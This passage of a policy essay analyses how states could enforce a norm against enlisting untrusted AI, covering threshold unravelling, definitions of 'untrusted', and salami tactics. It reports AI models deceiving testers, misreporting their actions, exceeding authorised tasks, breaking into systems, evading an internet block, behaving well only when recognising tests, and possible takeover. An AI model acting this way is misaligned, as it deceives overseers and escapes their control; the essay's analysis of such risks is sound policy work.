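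Witnesses who seldom confuse the levels do much better. Suppose that each reads the correct level 90% of the time, one level too high 5% of the time and one level too low 5% of the time. On a long scale where every level is equally likely, a witness whose reading is just over the line can be about 91% sure that the other witness's reading is over it too. If the first reading is just under the line, that probability is only about 9%. A threshold can then hold for any p between those figures. C and D might use a short scale on which AI gives no help, gives advice, writes plans or commands forces. These levels are nearly categories, and a limit set on this scale would be easier to enforce than one counted in hours.

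Hou (2026), in *Coordination on a Grid*, studies this effect in a more general game. Coarser reports give two people exactly the same reading more often, which widens the range of cutoffs that can sustain themselves. But with a wide range, C might settle on "no plans" and D on "no command", since either limit would be stable if both shared it. Coarse reports also help only if they are all that the witnesses have. If C's spies also give it a private estimate in hours, C will start to worry again about cases close to the line.

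The basic model also assumes that C and D don't care how large the breach is. But an AI that overpowers A and B would probably threaten C and D as well, so they have more to gain from stopping heavy use than light use. Hoffman and colleagues find that a single threshold can hold if the benefit of punishing rises steeply enough with the size of the breach. That threshold depends on the witnesses' own payoffs, so if C and D find it worthwhile to act only at 5,000 hours, a treaty limit of 1,000 does little to make them act sooner. A single threshold can also be an equilibrium if moderate levels of AI use are more likely than extreme ones, but again its position doesn't depend on where the danger lies.

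Experiments suggest that people can coordinate on a threshold when the underlying number affects their payoffs. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compared groups who shared the same information with groups whose members each had private information. Behaviour differed only slightly, and the point at which people coordinated was about equally predictable in both. If C and D have a strong direct interest in stopping heavy AI use, private estimates may therefore disrupt coordination less than the basic model suggests.

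Graded responses may help too. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (Lee, Murase and Baek, 2021) modelled people who decide how much to help each other according to reputations that vary continuously. In the model, cooperation could survive errors and incomplete information if its benefits were large enough relative to what the helpers gave up. C might similarly reduce its trade with A by 2% for a small breach and 20% for a large one, so that a small disagreement with D would lead to only a small difference in sanctions. But the model started with a population in which everyone already cooperated and had a good reputation, and tested it against slight variations. The results in *The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms* (2023) are less encouraging. Simulated societies with noisier information tended to be smaller and more selfish,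 and their members kept punishing one another despite having abundant resources. Graded sanctions also help less when each state wants its sanctions to match the other's, since C must still guess what D will do.

### Do people punish by category?

Yoeli and colleagues tested whether people's judgments fit the theory. They gave 501 people in the United States and Canada five short stories. Each story had one version without the act in question and ten in which someone did it to different degrees. In one story, a government executed between one and ten peaceful protest leaders, and its allies considered how to respond. The table gives one result from each story. The first column of numbers shows the estimated change in people's answers between no act and the smallest act, and the second shows the average change for each further level.

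| Question | First step | Each further level |
|---|---|---|
| Should allies denounce the executions? (1 to 10 victims) | 1.48 | 0.01 |
| Should a country defend an invaded island? (1,000 to 10,000 residents) | 1.06 | 0.04* |
| How wrong was the shoplifting? ($2 to $20) | 2.28 | 0.03* |
| How long a prison sentence is fair for letting a man die to save a car? (he had 1 to 10 years left) | 0.67 | 0.01 |
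| How altruistic was the volunteer? (1 to 10 hours a week) | 1.88 | 0.03* |

Asterisks mark statistically significant changes per level. Participants reacted mostly to whether the act had happened at all, but its size also mattered. For the island, the nine further steps of 0.04 each add up to about a third of the first step. Participants also thought much better of an ally that denounced the executions than of one that did nothing, and the number of victims barely affected this difference.

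These results fit the theory but don't test its mechanism. Each participant saw only one version of each story, so they had no other number of victims to compare it with. Someone who reads about three executions may not know whether three is a lot. A stronger test would show the same people several versions and use a range much wider than one to ten victims.

Yoeli and colleagues also ran a game with real money and 578 participants. A player called the Roller chose between a fair die and one that favoured the Roller on five of its six sides. If the roll went against the Roller's partner, the partner lost either half or all of a 50-cent bonus. Some participants were outsiders who could pay to reduce the Roller's bonus. Others were in the partner's position and could pay to leave the game. The theory predicts that the size of the possible loss affects decisions to punish the Roller less than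 decisions to leave, because people can leave without coordinating with anyone.

As predicted, the size of the loss had a stronger effect on what people would pay to leave than on how much they punished, a statistically significant difference of 0.35 (p = 0.025). But the people who paid to leave stood to lose their own money, which is a good reason to care about the amount whether or not the theory is right. Choosing the unfair die increased both responses, by 0.30 for leaving and 0.26 for punishing. The gap between leaving and punishing was not significantly larger for the size of the loss than for unfairness (0.07, p = 0.825), but Yoeli and colleagues had warned that the study was too small to detect that effect.

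The punishers in this game also acted alone, so they had nobody to coordinate with. At best, the game shows that people carry over habits from settings where they do need to coordinate, as Hoffman and colleagues had suggested.

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) tests unravelling more directly. In the study, 802 people played a game about two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart, each knowing only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they do best to meet in the canteen for coffee. Going to their separate offices is slightly worse, and both are heavily penalised if only one goes to the canteen. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office.

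A player who arrives at 8:50 has to worry that their colleague will arrive at 9:00, so the office is safer. A player who arrives at 8:40 then has to worry that their colleague will arrive at 8:50 and go to the office for that reason. The same argument applies at 8:30 and at every earlier arrival time, so the only safe strategy is never to have coffee.

Hardly anyone followed it. Players usually went to the canteen if they arrived before 8:50 and to the office if they arrived later, and at 8:50 they were split about evenly. More than 80% of pairs met in the canteen when both arrived before 8:50, but almost half of the pairs in which someone arrived at 8:50 failed to coordinate. Players didn't abandon the cutoff over 10 rounds online or 30 in the classroom, even though it cost online players most of their $10 starting bonus. They kept an average of $2.36, while two players who always went to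 the office could each have kept $9.80.

C and D may therefore keep to a threshold for longer than the model predicts. If A went far over 1,000 hours, they might well punish it together, but close to the limit they could fail about as often as they succeeded. Governments also have more time and better advisers than the players did, which could help them see the danger but could also lead them to carry the slippery-slope reasoning further.

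A threshold could be easier to enforce together if those enforcing it have similar sources of information. In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer gave players in a coordination game random signals that had no effect on their payoffs. Highly correlated private signals could influence what players did, even though no equilibrium of the game supported this. If C and D rely on the same satellite company, their estimates will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and they may manage to act together on those estimates.

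### Are categories just easier to notice?

A simpler explanation for why so many norms are categorical is that people may find categories easier to notice, describe and remember than quantities, whether or not anyone has to coordinate. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025) argues that weak biases in how people teach and draw inferences can produce norms as one group of learners passes its habits to the next. If people learn "never use gas" more reliably than "use gas only when it saves lives", the first rule could spread even without the sanctioning game.

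Hoffman and colleagues accept that this is part of the explanation but doubt that it is all of it. They point to decisions, such as those over Iwo Jima and Syria, in which the category still mattered even though the stakes were high and leaders had time to deliberate. This is only moderately persuasive, because a leader who understands every detail may still want a rule that soldiers, voters and foreign governments can grasp easily.

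Many of their historical examples also fit both explanations. American colonists protested against a new tax on tea, even though cuts to other taxes had lowered their overall rate. The tea tax was a new category, which would have helped protesters coordinate, but it was also easier to notice than a change in the overall rate.

Their best argument is that only the coordination theory predicts that people will rely on categories more when they have to punish together than when they act alone. The contrast between pollution agencies and international sanctions fits this prediction. The game with the Roller was meant to test it in the laboratory, but the evidence is weak.

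Both explanations favour "any AI help" over "more than modest AI help", so A and B don't need to know which is right to choose between those two. It matters more which is right if they want a threshold. If the only problem were that C and D had trouble noticing how much AI A was using, each could solve it by buying better instruments. In the coordination model, cutting the maximum error from 100 hours to 10 only shortens each step of the slide from 37 hours to about 4. That might delay the slide, but C and D would do better to publish one rough estimate together than to keep two precise ones secret.

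## Who decides that an AI is untrusted?

C and D could enforce a limit on hours of AI use if they both read the same meter. No meter measures trust, so a norm against untrusted AI requires someone to decide which systems are untrusted. Who can decide depends on what "untrusted" means, and the word has at least four meanings.

| Meaning of "untrusted" | Who judges | On what evidence | Could a rival judge the same? |
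|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet shown to be safe | Whoever needs convincing | The lack of a good argument that the AI is safe | Yes, as long as nobody can show that any advanced AI is safe |
| Suspected on evidence | The developer or the user | Internal tests and logs | Only if it can see them |
| Caught acting against instructions | The developer, outside testers or a victim | A recorded incident | Yes, if the incident becomes public |
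| Outside anyone's control | Whoever finds it running | Nobody can direct it or shut it down | Often |

In the strait dispute, A's AI is untrusted in the first two senses, because nobody has shown it to be safe and its engineers have some evidence for their suspicions. But nobody has caught it disobeying, and it still runs in A's own data centres. A could therefore enlist it and claim to be keeping the norm, while B, using a stricter meaning, would consider that an open breach.

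"Not yet shown to be safe" comes closest to the definition used so far, because it puts the burden of proof on the user, but it is very broad. In a lawsuit over Anthropic's models, the United States government conceded that they were no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If every leading model is a black box, this meaning probably covers all of them, and the norm becomes close to "no advanced AI". That norm is fairly easy for a rival to apply until A announces that it has proved its AI safe, and C and D must decide whether they believe the proof.

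Defining "untrusted" as "suspected on evidence" would fit the danger more closely, but B can't see A's evidence. This definition would also give A's generals a reason to want their engineers to run fewer tests, since a worrying result would make an AI forbidden.

The narrowest meaning of "untrusted" is "outside anyone's control." It would cover the escaped AIs that Shulman imagined approaching a lagging government, but A and B could still enlist the systems they already run.

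### A scale behind the label

Suppose C and D agree to call an AI untrusted if it has more than a 10% chance of turning on its users. Each estimates this chance for A's AI, and each estimate can be off by up to 10 percentage points in either direction. Under the same assumptions as in the 1,000-hour example, the estimate at which they would punish A rises to about 13.7% after one round, 17.3% after two and 21% after three. Neither would then punish A on an estimate of 20%, which is the risk that the two governments face in the strait. A rule of "no untrusted AI" can therefore slide in the same way as "not much gas", even though it sounds as clear as "no gas".

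Trust is also harder to compare than hours of use. A's engineers can read logs that C will never see. Even with the same logs, C and A may accept different amounts of risk, because a government about to lose a war has more reason to gamble than a neutral one.

Trust can also depend on the task. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed its model Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet do this reliably. C might agree with him and count Claude as trusted for analysis, while D might object to any military use, without either being mistaken about the evidence.

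### Does an incident settle the matter?

Catching an AI in the act lets witnesses respond to an event instead of an estimate. Judging by the record of 2026, this seems to avoid only some of these problems.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal tests had found more deception than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. At the same time, it had become less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety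 systems, described a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Judging an AI by incidents still requires a threshold. OpenAI set this one for a product it meant to sell to the public. A government that needed an AI for a war could set a lower threshold based on the same results. Shelving a public release also doesn't by itself prevent a developer from using the model internally.

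OpenAI had already released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Before that release, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave it simulated hacking tasks. In 29.2% of runs, it completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, tampering with software that its target relied on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* puts the rate at 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, though the institute used a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers. In some tests, it attacked simulated targets after the testers had told it that anything not on their list was out of bounds.

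OpenAI's models have also broken limits outside simulations. Its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a smaller case from 20 September, in which a model in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

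So "caught acting against instructions", read literally, already covers the leading models of at least one major developer. If a single breach is enough, it could eventually cover almost any model that is tested thoroughly. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 37% chance of completing 100 independent runs without a breach, but almost no chance of completing 1,000. GPT-5.5 went through a smaller set of tests, so its clean record is weaker evidence than a clean record in a large set would be.

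Treating an AI as untrusted after a single breach would penalise the side that tests more. If A runs 1,000 tests and publishes the results while B runs ten and publishes nothing, A is more likely to find and report a breach. Its AI could then be labelled untrusted while B's is not, even if the two systems are identical. Requiring several breaches, or a serious one, would spare models with a single minor lapse, but the two sides would then have to agree on how many breaches are enough or what counts as serious.

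They might also disagree about whether a breach took place. Astra sometimes reasoned that a step was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, because it thought the step was harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. A could excuse its AI on the same grounds. It could also retrain the AI after an incident, give it a new version number and claim that the "untrusted" label no longer applied. OpenAI plans to keep refining the model behind GPT-6.1 Astra, and it would not be obvious when C and D should start trusting the result.

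### When an AI recognises a test

The AI Security Institute warned that Astra might have behaved differently because it knew it was in a simulation, but still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions. An AI that believes a target is fake may attack it because it expects nobody to get hurt. Its users could argue that the test is weak evidence of how it would treat real targets.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose that before any tests, C thinks there is a 50% chance that A's AI is disloyal. A disloyal AI that can't recognise tests might misbehave in, say, 10% of them. It would then have only a 0.5% chance of behaving well in 50 tests, so 50 clean results should reduce C's suspicion to about 0.5%. But if a disloyal AI recognises 98% of tests, behaves well in those and misbehaves in 10% of the rest, it will misbehave in only 0.2% of all tests. It then has a 90% chance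 of passing all 50, and the same clean results should reduce C's suspicion only to about 48%.

A and C may therefore draw very different conclusions from identical results if they disagree about how often the AI recognises a test, which neither can easily measure. Recognition matters less when the evidence comes from real incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but a norm that applies only after such incidents offers little protection against an AI that misbehaves only when it expects to win.

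A developer's own rating has the same weakness, and the developer also has a conflict of interest. OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6.1 Astra is relatively credible because it delayed a product the company wanted to sell. A favourable rating would deserve less weight, and a rival government would probably give it none. Ratings can also measure something other than trustworthiness. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at the "critical" level for cybersecurity, which describes how much damage the model could do, not whether it would obey.

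### The Pentagon's "supply-chain risk"

A dispute between Anthropic and the United States Department of Defense shows how a government can use such a label when it wants something else from a developer. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In late 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

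On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on Claude. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth ordered the designation.

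The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also test each new model before approving it. By August the government had backed away from its claim about hidden access, and its only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that it could not "trust" the company. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei one day after Hegseth formally designated the company to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

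On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in a case about a second law that Hegseth had used. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) traces the split to the meaning of "risk". The law in Lin's case required a bad motive, but the appeals court's majority held that the second law did not. According to the ruling, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It was therefore enough that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation.

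The majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had considered what appear to be the same refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found no sign that the agency thought they were malicious. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in November that the court would probably agree to do so.

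The two courts could question both sides and draw on much of the same evidence, but they applied different definitions and gave different answers. C and D would have less evidence, no judge above them and more reason to favour their friends.

The Pentagon also kept using the AI it had called a risk. In March, American forces were relying on Claude in their operations against Iran, according to Manson and Eastland's *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk*. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* reported that an internal memo allowed exemptions from the planned phase-out for critical missions with no viable alternative. A similar exemption would ruin a norm between A and B, because a government that is losing a war can nearly always say it has no alternative.

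Accounts differ on when the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved to other models, and that work on Maven, the Pentagon's main intelligence platform, had moved "months ago". MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that an official later told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. But it also reports that people familiar with the matter said the department had been using Claude as recently as the week before, including against Iran, and that several of them said Claude had been part of Maven. If people close to the Pentagon disagree about this, a foreign government would struggle to determine who is right.

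The Pentagon mainly feared that a supplier would limit what the Pentagon could do, so this was not a case of a government enlisting an AI that it believed had hostile aims of its own. At the appeal hearing, the judges raised Claude's unpredictability, which is common to AI models, but the government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust and pointed to the prospect of "new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In this sense, an AI is trusted less if its maker says that it isn't ready to kill without supervision, and more if its maker sets no conditions. A norm that relied on such judgments could push A and B towards the AIs that seem most obedient, even though a disloyal AI has good reason to seem obedient.

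It could also discourage developers from giving warnings. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a group aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon partly by citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI. A company that expects its rivals or its government to quote its warnings against it has a reason to publish fewer of them.

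### Would "the rival's AI" be a clearer line?

Governments already have an easier way to sort suppliers, by country of origin. Congress passed the law in Lin's case in 2010 because it worried that a globalised technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack. The law refers to sabotage by an "adversary", and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label has more often gone to companies with suspected ties to adversarial governments. The Pentagon took a category meant mainly for foreign threats and applied it to Anthropic, an American company.

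"The rival's AI" does well on most of the tests for a clear line. It is distinct in kind, much as Schelling's border was. It comes to mind more readily than "misaligned AI" because soldiers and voters already know who the rival is. C and D can usually find out which country a developer is based in without test results. They might struggle to classify an AI that A's engineers built from B's published code, but such cases are easier to argue about than an AI's hidden aims.

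A rule that only bars each side from using the other's AI doesn't address the danger. A and B can still each enlist their own, and both governments end up in the worst cell of the original table, with 1.9 each and a 36% chance that an AI takes over. The rule is stable without any punishment, but only because neither side was tempted to break it, since A would hardly let B's AI plan its campaign anyway.

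The rule might even increase the danger. If people in A come to think of untrusted AI as foreign AI, an engineer who warns about A's own system can seem to be helping the enemy. C and D could divide in the same way if C buys its AI from A and D buys from B. Each would tend to distrust the other side's systems, and they would find it harder to work together to punish either government.

Knowing an AI's origin would still help in one case. Suppose A's AI escapes and offers to work for B. B's engineers may have no evidence about its aims, but they know where it came from. A habit of refusing the rival's AI would give B a simple reason to turn it away. B might still accept it, since it could bring A's war plans with it.

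## How could small steps in AI help wear a line away?

Even if A, B and the two neutral states all agree that A's AI is untrusted, they could disagree about how much help counts as enlisting it. A government that wants more help can take it gradually and point out each time how small the change is.

### From an edited memo to a data centre of its own

The table lists eight kinds of help that A's navy might take from its AI in the dispute over the strait. The agents in the sixth row are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, and credentials are the passwords and keys that give them access.

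| Kind of help | Example | Who checks it | Can A undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edited memo | The AI shortens an admiral's memo | The admiral reads all of it | Yes |
| Reviewed code | The AI writes a program that tracks fuel | An engineer reads it before anyone runs it | Yes |
| Unreviewed code | The AI writes radar software that goes into service after passing automatic tests | Nobody reads it | Only if someone finds the fault |
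| Intelligence analysis | The AI reads intercepted messages and warns that B's fleet is about to sail | Analysts check a sample | Not once A has acted on the warning |
| Operational planning | The AI draws up a plan to seize the strait | Staff officers, who may miss a hidden weakness | Until the fleet sails |
| Agents holding credentials | AI agents log in to the navy's network and order supplies | Officers read the logs afterwards | Partly, as the agents may have left themselves a way back in |
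| AI in charge of research or units | The AI decides how to train its successor, or directs a drone squadron | Officers see the results | With difficulty |
| Lasting resources or promises | A gives the AI its own data centre, or promises never to retrain it | Depends on the terms | Only by breaking its word |

Armed forces are already well past the first row. Claude was the first model used in the US military's most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026).

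In the last row, A gives the AI something instead of only using its work. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) describes a similar problem between humans, called Ethelred's trap after the English king who paid Danish invaders to go away. If giving the other side resources makes it a bigger threat, a government may prefer to fight at once. An AI with its own data centre could likewise use it to bargain for a second one. Baliga and Sjöström add that a series of short deals can sometimes avoid a war, if the other side's power grows gradually with its wealth and it can keep short-term promises. A might therefore prefer to give its AI resources in small instalments, which outsiders would find harder to recognise as a breach than one large transfer.

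### Why the kinds of help have no single order

The table combines at least four measures: what task the AI does, how much it decides for itself, how closely people check its work, and how easily they can undo it. These don't always rise together, so the steps don't form a single ladder. Suppose A's AI drafts a plan to seize the strait, and officers spend a week reviewing it in detail. Another copy of the AI orders food for the naval canteens with its own password, and nobody checks what it does. The canteen work ranks lower than the plan by task, but higher by autonomy and lack of review.

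One act clearly involves more help than another only if it ranks higher on all four measures. If the four rankings were unrelated, only one pair of acts in eight would have a clear order. In practice the share is higher because the rankings are related. The most important tasks, for example, are often the hardest to undo. But C and D could still reasonably disagree about many of the remaining pairs.

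This is a problem for a short scale that runs from advice to plans to command, because it ranks help only by task. A could stay at the level of advice for years while its officers gradually stopped checking the advice, and C would record no change.

Existing proposals tend to draw lines by task too. Plummer (2025), in *Operating AI in the Gray Zone*, sorts the ways the United States might use AI against rivals short of war. He would prohibit large deception campaigns, restrict the use of AI to predict an enemy's wartime decisions, and permit early warning of threats. Plummer, a former defence official, thinks the difficulty is that AI is too portable, because a model that helps missiles find enemy ships can also help a government target voters. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told staff in February 2026 that the company would draw the same two lines as Anthropic, against mass surveillance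 and autonomous lethal weapons. These lines are easier to state than a limit on the amount of help, but they leave most kinds of help unrestricted. An untrusted AI could plan A's whole campaign as long as a person gave the order to fire.

### Help from an AI that the navy never touches

A can also benefit from an untrusted AI indirectly. A contractor might use it to write software that the navy then buys, or an ally might pass on battle plans that it produced. A could even train a new model on the untrusted model's output, which is a common and inexpensive way to transfer abilities between AIs. If the new model passes its tests, A can claim to rely only on a trusted AI. But the new model may have picked up faults, or even aims, that the old one put into the training data.

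A norm against all indirect help would cover much of modern software, including programs whose makers no longer know which parts an AI wrote. But if the norm allowed indirect help, A could hire a contractor to do whatever its own staff may not do.

### The starting point is already far from zero

AI companies rely heavily on AI in their race with one another. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed.

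These are the companies' own figures, and neither company has an obvious reason to understate them. AI may also write long, routine stretches of code while people make the important choices, so its share of the code may overstate its share of the thinking. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude leads, which makes that figure harder to trust. But even if the true shares are half as large, two companies that agreed to take no help from AI they can't fully trust would have to stop or redo much of their work.

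The rivals could agree not to expand their use of AI beyond its present level. Schelling's respondents tended to leave things as they were, so that level might stand out to both sides. But it changes quickly. On Anthropic's figures, a freeze on AI-led research would have set the limit below 1% in February and at 26% in August. A freeze is a threshold norm, and a side that expects one has a reason to use more AI before signing.

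### How salami tactics work

Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) how a limit can fail without anyone openly defying it. A child told not to go into the water will sit on the bank and put both feet in, since that isn't yet "in" the water. If the parent lets this pass, the child stands up, which puts no more of their body under water. Then the child starts wading, and goes a little deeper while the parent considers whether this is any different. Soon the parent is calling to them not to swim out of sight. These are salami tactics, named after taking a sausage one thin slice at a time. Schelling thought they worked where there is "no sharp qualitative division" between a minor offence and a major one.

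Some invented numbers show why C might behave like the parent. Suppose A can reach full enlistment in ten steps, and C loses 0.1 in security with each one. C would lose 0.3 by imposing sanctions that make A give up its AI help. If C judges each step separately, none is worth punishing. But after ten steps C has lost 1, more than three times what it would have lost by imposing the sanctions.

C would punish the first step if it knew that the other nine were coming, but often no more steps follow the first. Let q be the chance that A will take all ten steps, and suppose that otherwise it stops after one. If C does nothing, its expected loss is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.1. This is more than 0.3 only if q is above about 22%, and C might well estimate a lower chance when the first step is an edited memo.

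These tactics can defeat a single enforcer that sees everything, whereas a threshold unravels only if there are at least two witnesses who are unsure of each other. A can even wear the line away without trying to deceive anyone. If each step adds a 2% risk that the AI will overpower both governments, A's leaders may find every step tolerable, but after 11 steps the total risk is about 20%.

Schelling noted a partial defence, which is that loopholes are less inviting when a country has a reputation for sometimes reacting when it didn't have to. Suppose A gains 0.1 from each step and would lose 1 if sanctioned. A then does better to stay put if each step carries more than a 10% chance of sanctions. If C imposed sanctions at roughly that rate, it would lose only about 0.03 per step on average, even if A kept going. But each time it did so, C would have to lose 0.3 to punish a step that harmed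 it by 0.1, and it might back down. Persuading D to join in sanctions over an edited memo would be harder still.

### Four weaknesses in a red line

The political scientist Dan Altman has studied how states get round each other's red lines, the limits beyond which they threaten to retaliate. They often use a fait accompli, which means taking a limited gain without permission and hoping that the rival will give way. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, gives the example of a robber who wants a man's wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take it, or threaten him until he hands it over. He uses a fait accompli if he grabs the wallet and bets that the man won't attack him to get it back.

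Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, compiled data on states' attempts since 1918 to seize small pieces of territory, and found that states gained land this way far more often than by threatening a rival into giving it up. Two-thirds of the seizures took place in grey areas, either islands placed awkwardly between two countries or stretches of unclear border. Altman also used declassified documents on the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis to show that states looked for gains they could make without openly firing on the other side. His slides from 2018 count 36 island seizures since 1918, of which only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands led to war. In the previous hundred years, no third country had fired a shot to defend the victim of such a seizure.

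The two-thirds figure suggests that weak lines cause seizures, but doesn't prove it. States may also seize disputed places because they believe they own them. Third countries' inaction is more worrying for A and B, because their norm depends on C and D. But sanctions are a much smaller burden than war, so C and D might do more about a breach than third countries did about islands.

Altman argues that a red line is especially vulnerable if it is arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete. A line on AI help could easily be all four.

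Salami tactics are most useful against arbitrary lines, which lie at no natural break. If A and B agree that an officer must spend ten minutes reviewing each order that an AI writes, nine minutes will seem almost as good, and then eight.

Imprecise lines leave the parties arguing about what counts as crossing them. Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?* quotes an American envoy's warning that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear advances got "too close for comfort", which left Iran to guess how close that was. A single word can cause the same problem. Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and in 1968 its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, argued that a weapon nobody had tested or announced would not count. Similarly, A could say that it hasn't "enlisted" an AI if its admirals rewrote the AI's plan before using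 it.

If a line is unverifiable, A can cross it in secret, and B's satellites can't show who drew up a fleet's orders.

If a line is incomplete, a rival can make the same gain another way. A ban on separating plutonium doesn't stop a country from enriching uranium instead, and a ban on AI in naval headquarters wouldn't stop a contractor's AI from writing the same plan elsewhere. States can use armed groups to get around a line in a similar way. A review on the policy site South Asian Voices describes Altman's view that Pakistan gained from the use of such groups against India because it was unclear who was attacking.

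Fixing one weakness in the line can make another worse. "No AI help, direct or indirect" leaves few loopholes, but B can't check all of A's suppliers, and "indirect" could mean almost anything. A proposal to limit AI development itself has met similar objections. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that the United States and China could deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. In a critique called *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the scheme's red lines are unclear and that the two countries couldn't monitor them.

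### Do defenders always give way?

Small steps force the other side to choose between accepting a loss and risking escalation. Maass (2025), in *Legal Deterrence by Denial*, argues that aggression below the level of armed force presents defenders with this choice and gives the aggressor the initiative. Defenders often have good reason to accept the loss.

But some defenders fight back. In 1999, Pakistani troops occupied positions near Kargil, on India's side of the line that divides Kashmir, without openly using force. India attacked them as soon as it discovered them, and Pakistan had to give up its gains, partly because of American diplomacy. The review in South Asian Voices concludes that Altman's theory explains little about rivals who readily use force against each other.

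B might respond more as India did, by expanding its own use of AI whenever it sees A's use grow. A would then gain no advantage from its small steps, but both rivals would be wearing the norm away.

Long series of small seizures also seem to be rare. Altman's data on territory since 1918 contain only a few cases in which one state repeatedly took land from another in peacetime, such as Germany's expansion in the 1930s. This somewhat reassures A and B, but it is probably easier to expand AI help in small steps than to seize land that way. Moving a border post requires soldiers and alarms the neighbours, while giving an AI agent one more password may take a minute and make an office run better.

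Altman doubts that clear declarations are enough to deter a fait accompli, and he often prefers tripwires. His example is the Western troops in West Berlin during the Cold War, whom the Soviet Union would have had to fight to seize the city. A rough equivalent for AI would be inspectors from C and D working inside A's data centres. A would have to deceive or expel them before going much further, and expelling them would be a single, conspicuous act. Altman warns that placing a tripwire can itself be a provocation, and A might see foreign inspectors as one.

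### What happened to AI developers' own thresholds

AI developers have tried to hold themselves to lines on a continuous scale. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) describes promises in which a developer commits to adopting certain safeguards if an AI is found to have a certain dangerous ability, and to delaying the work if those safeguards aren't ready. In its first policy of this kind, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI's first framework, released that December, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk, and ruled out further development of any model that was still critical after safeguards.

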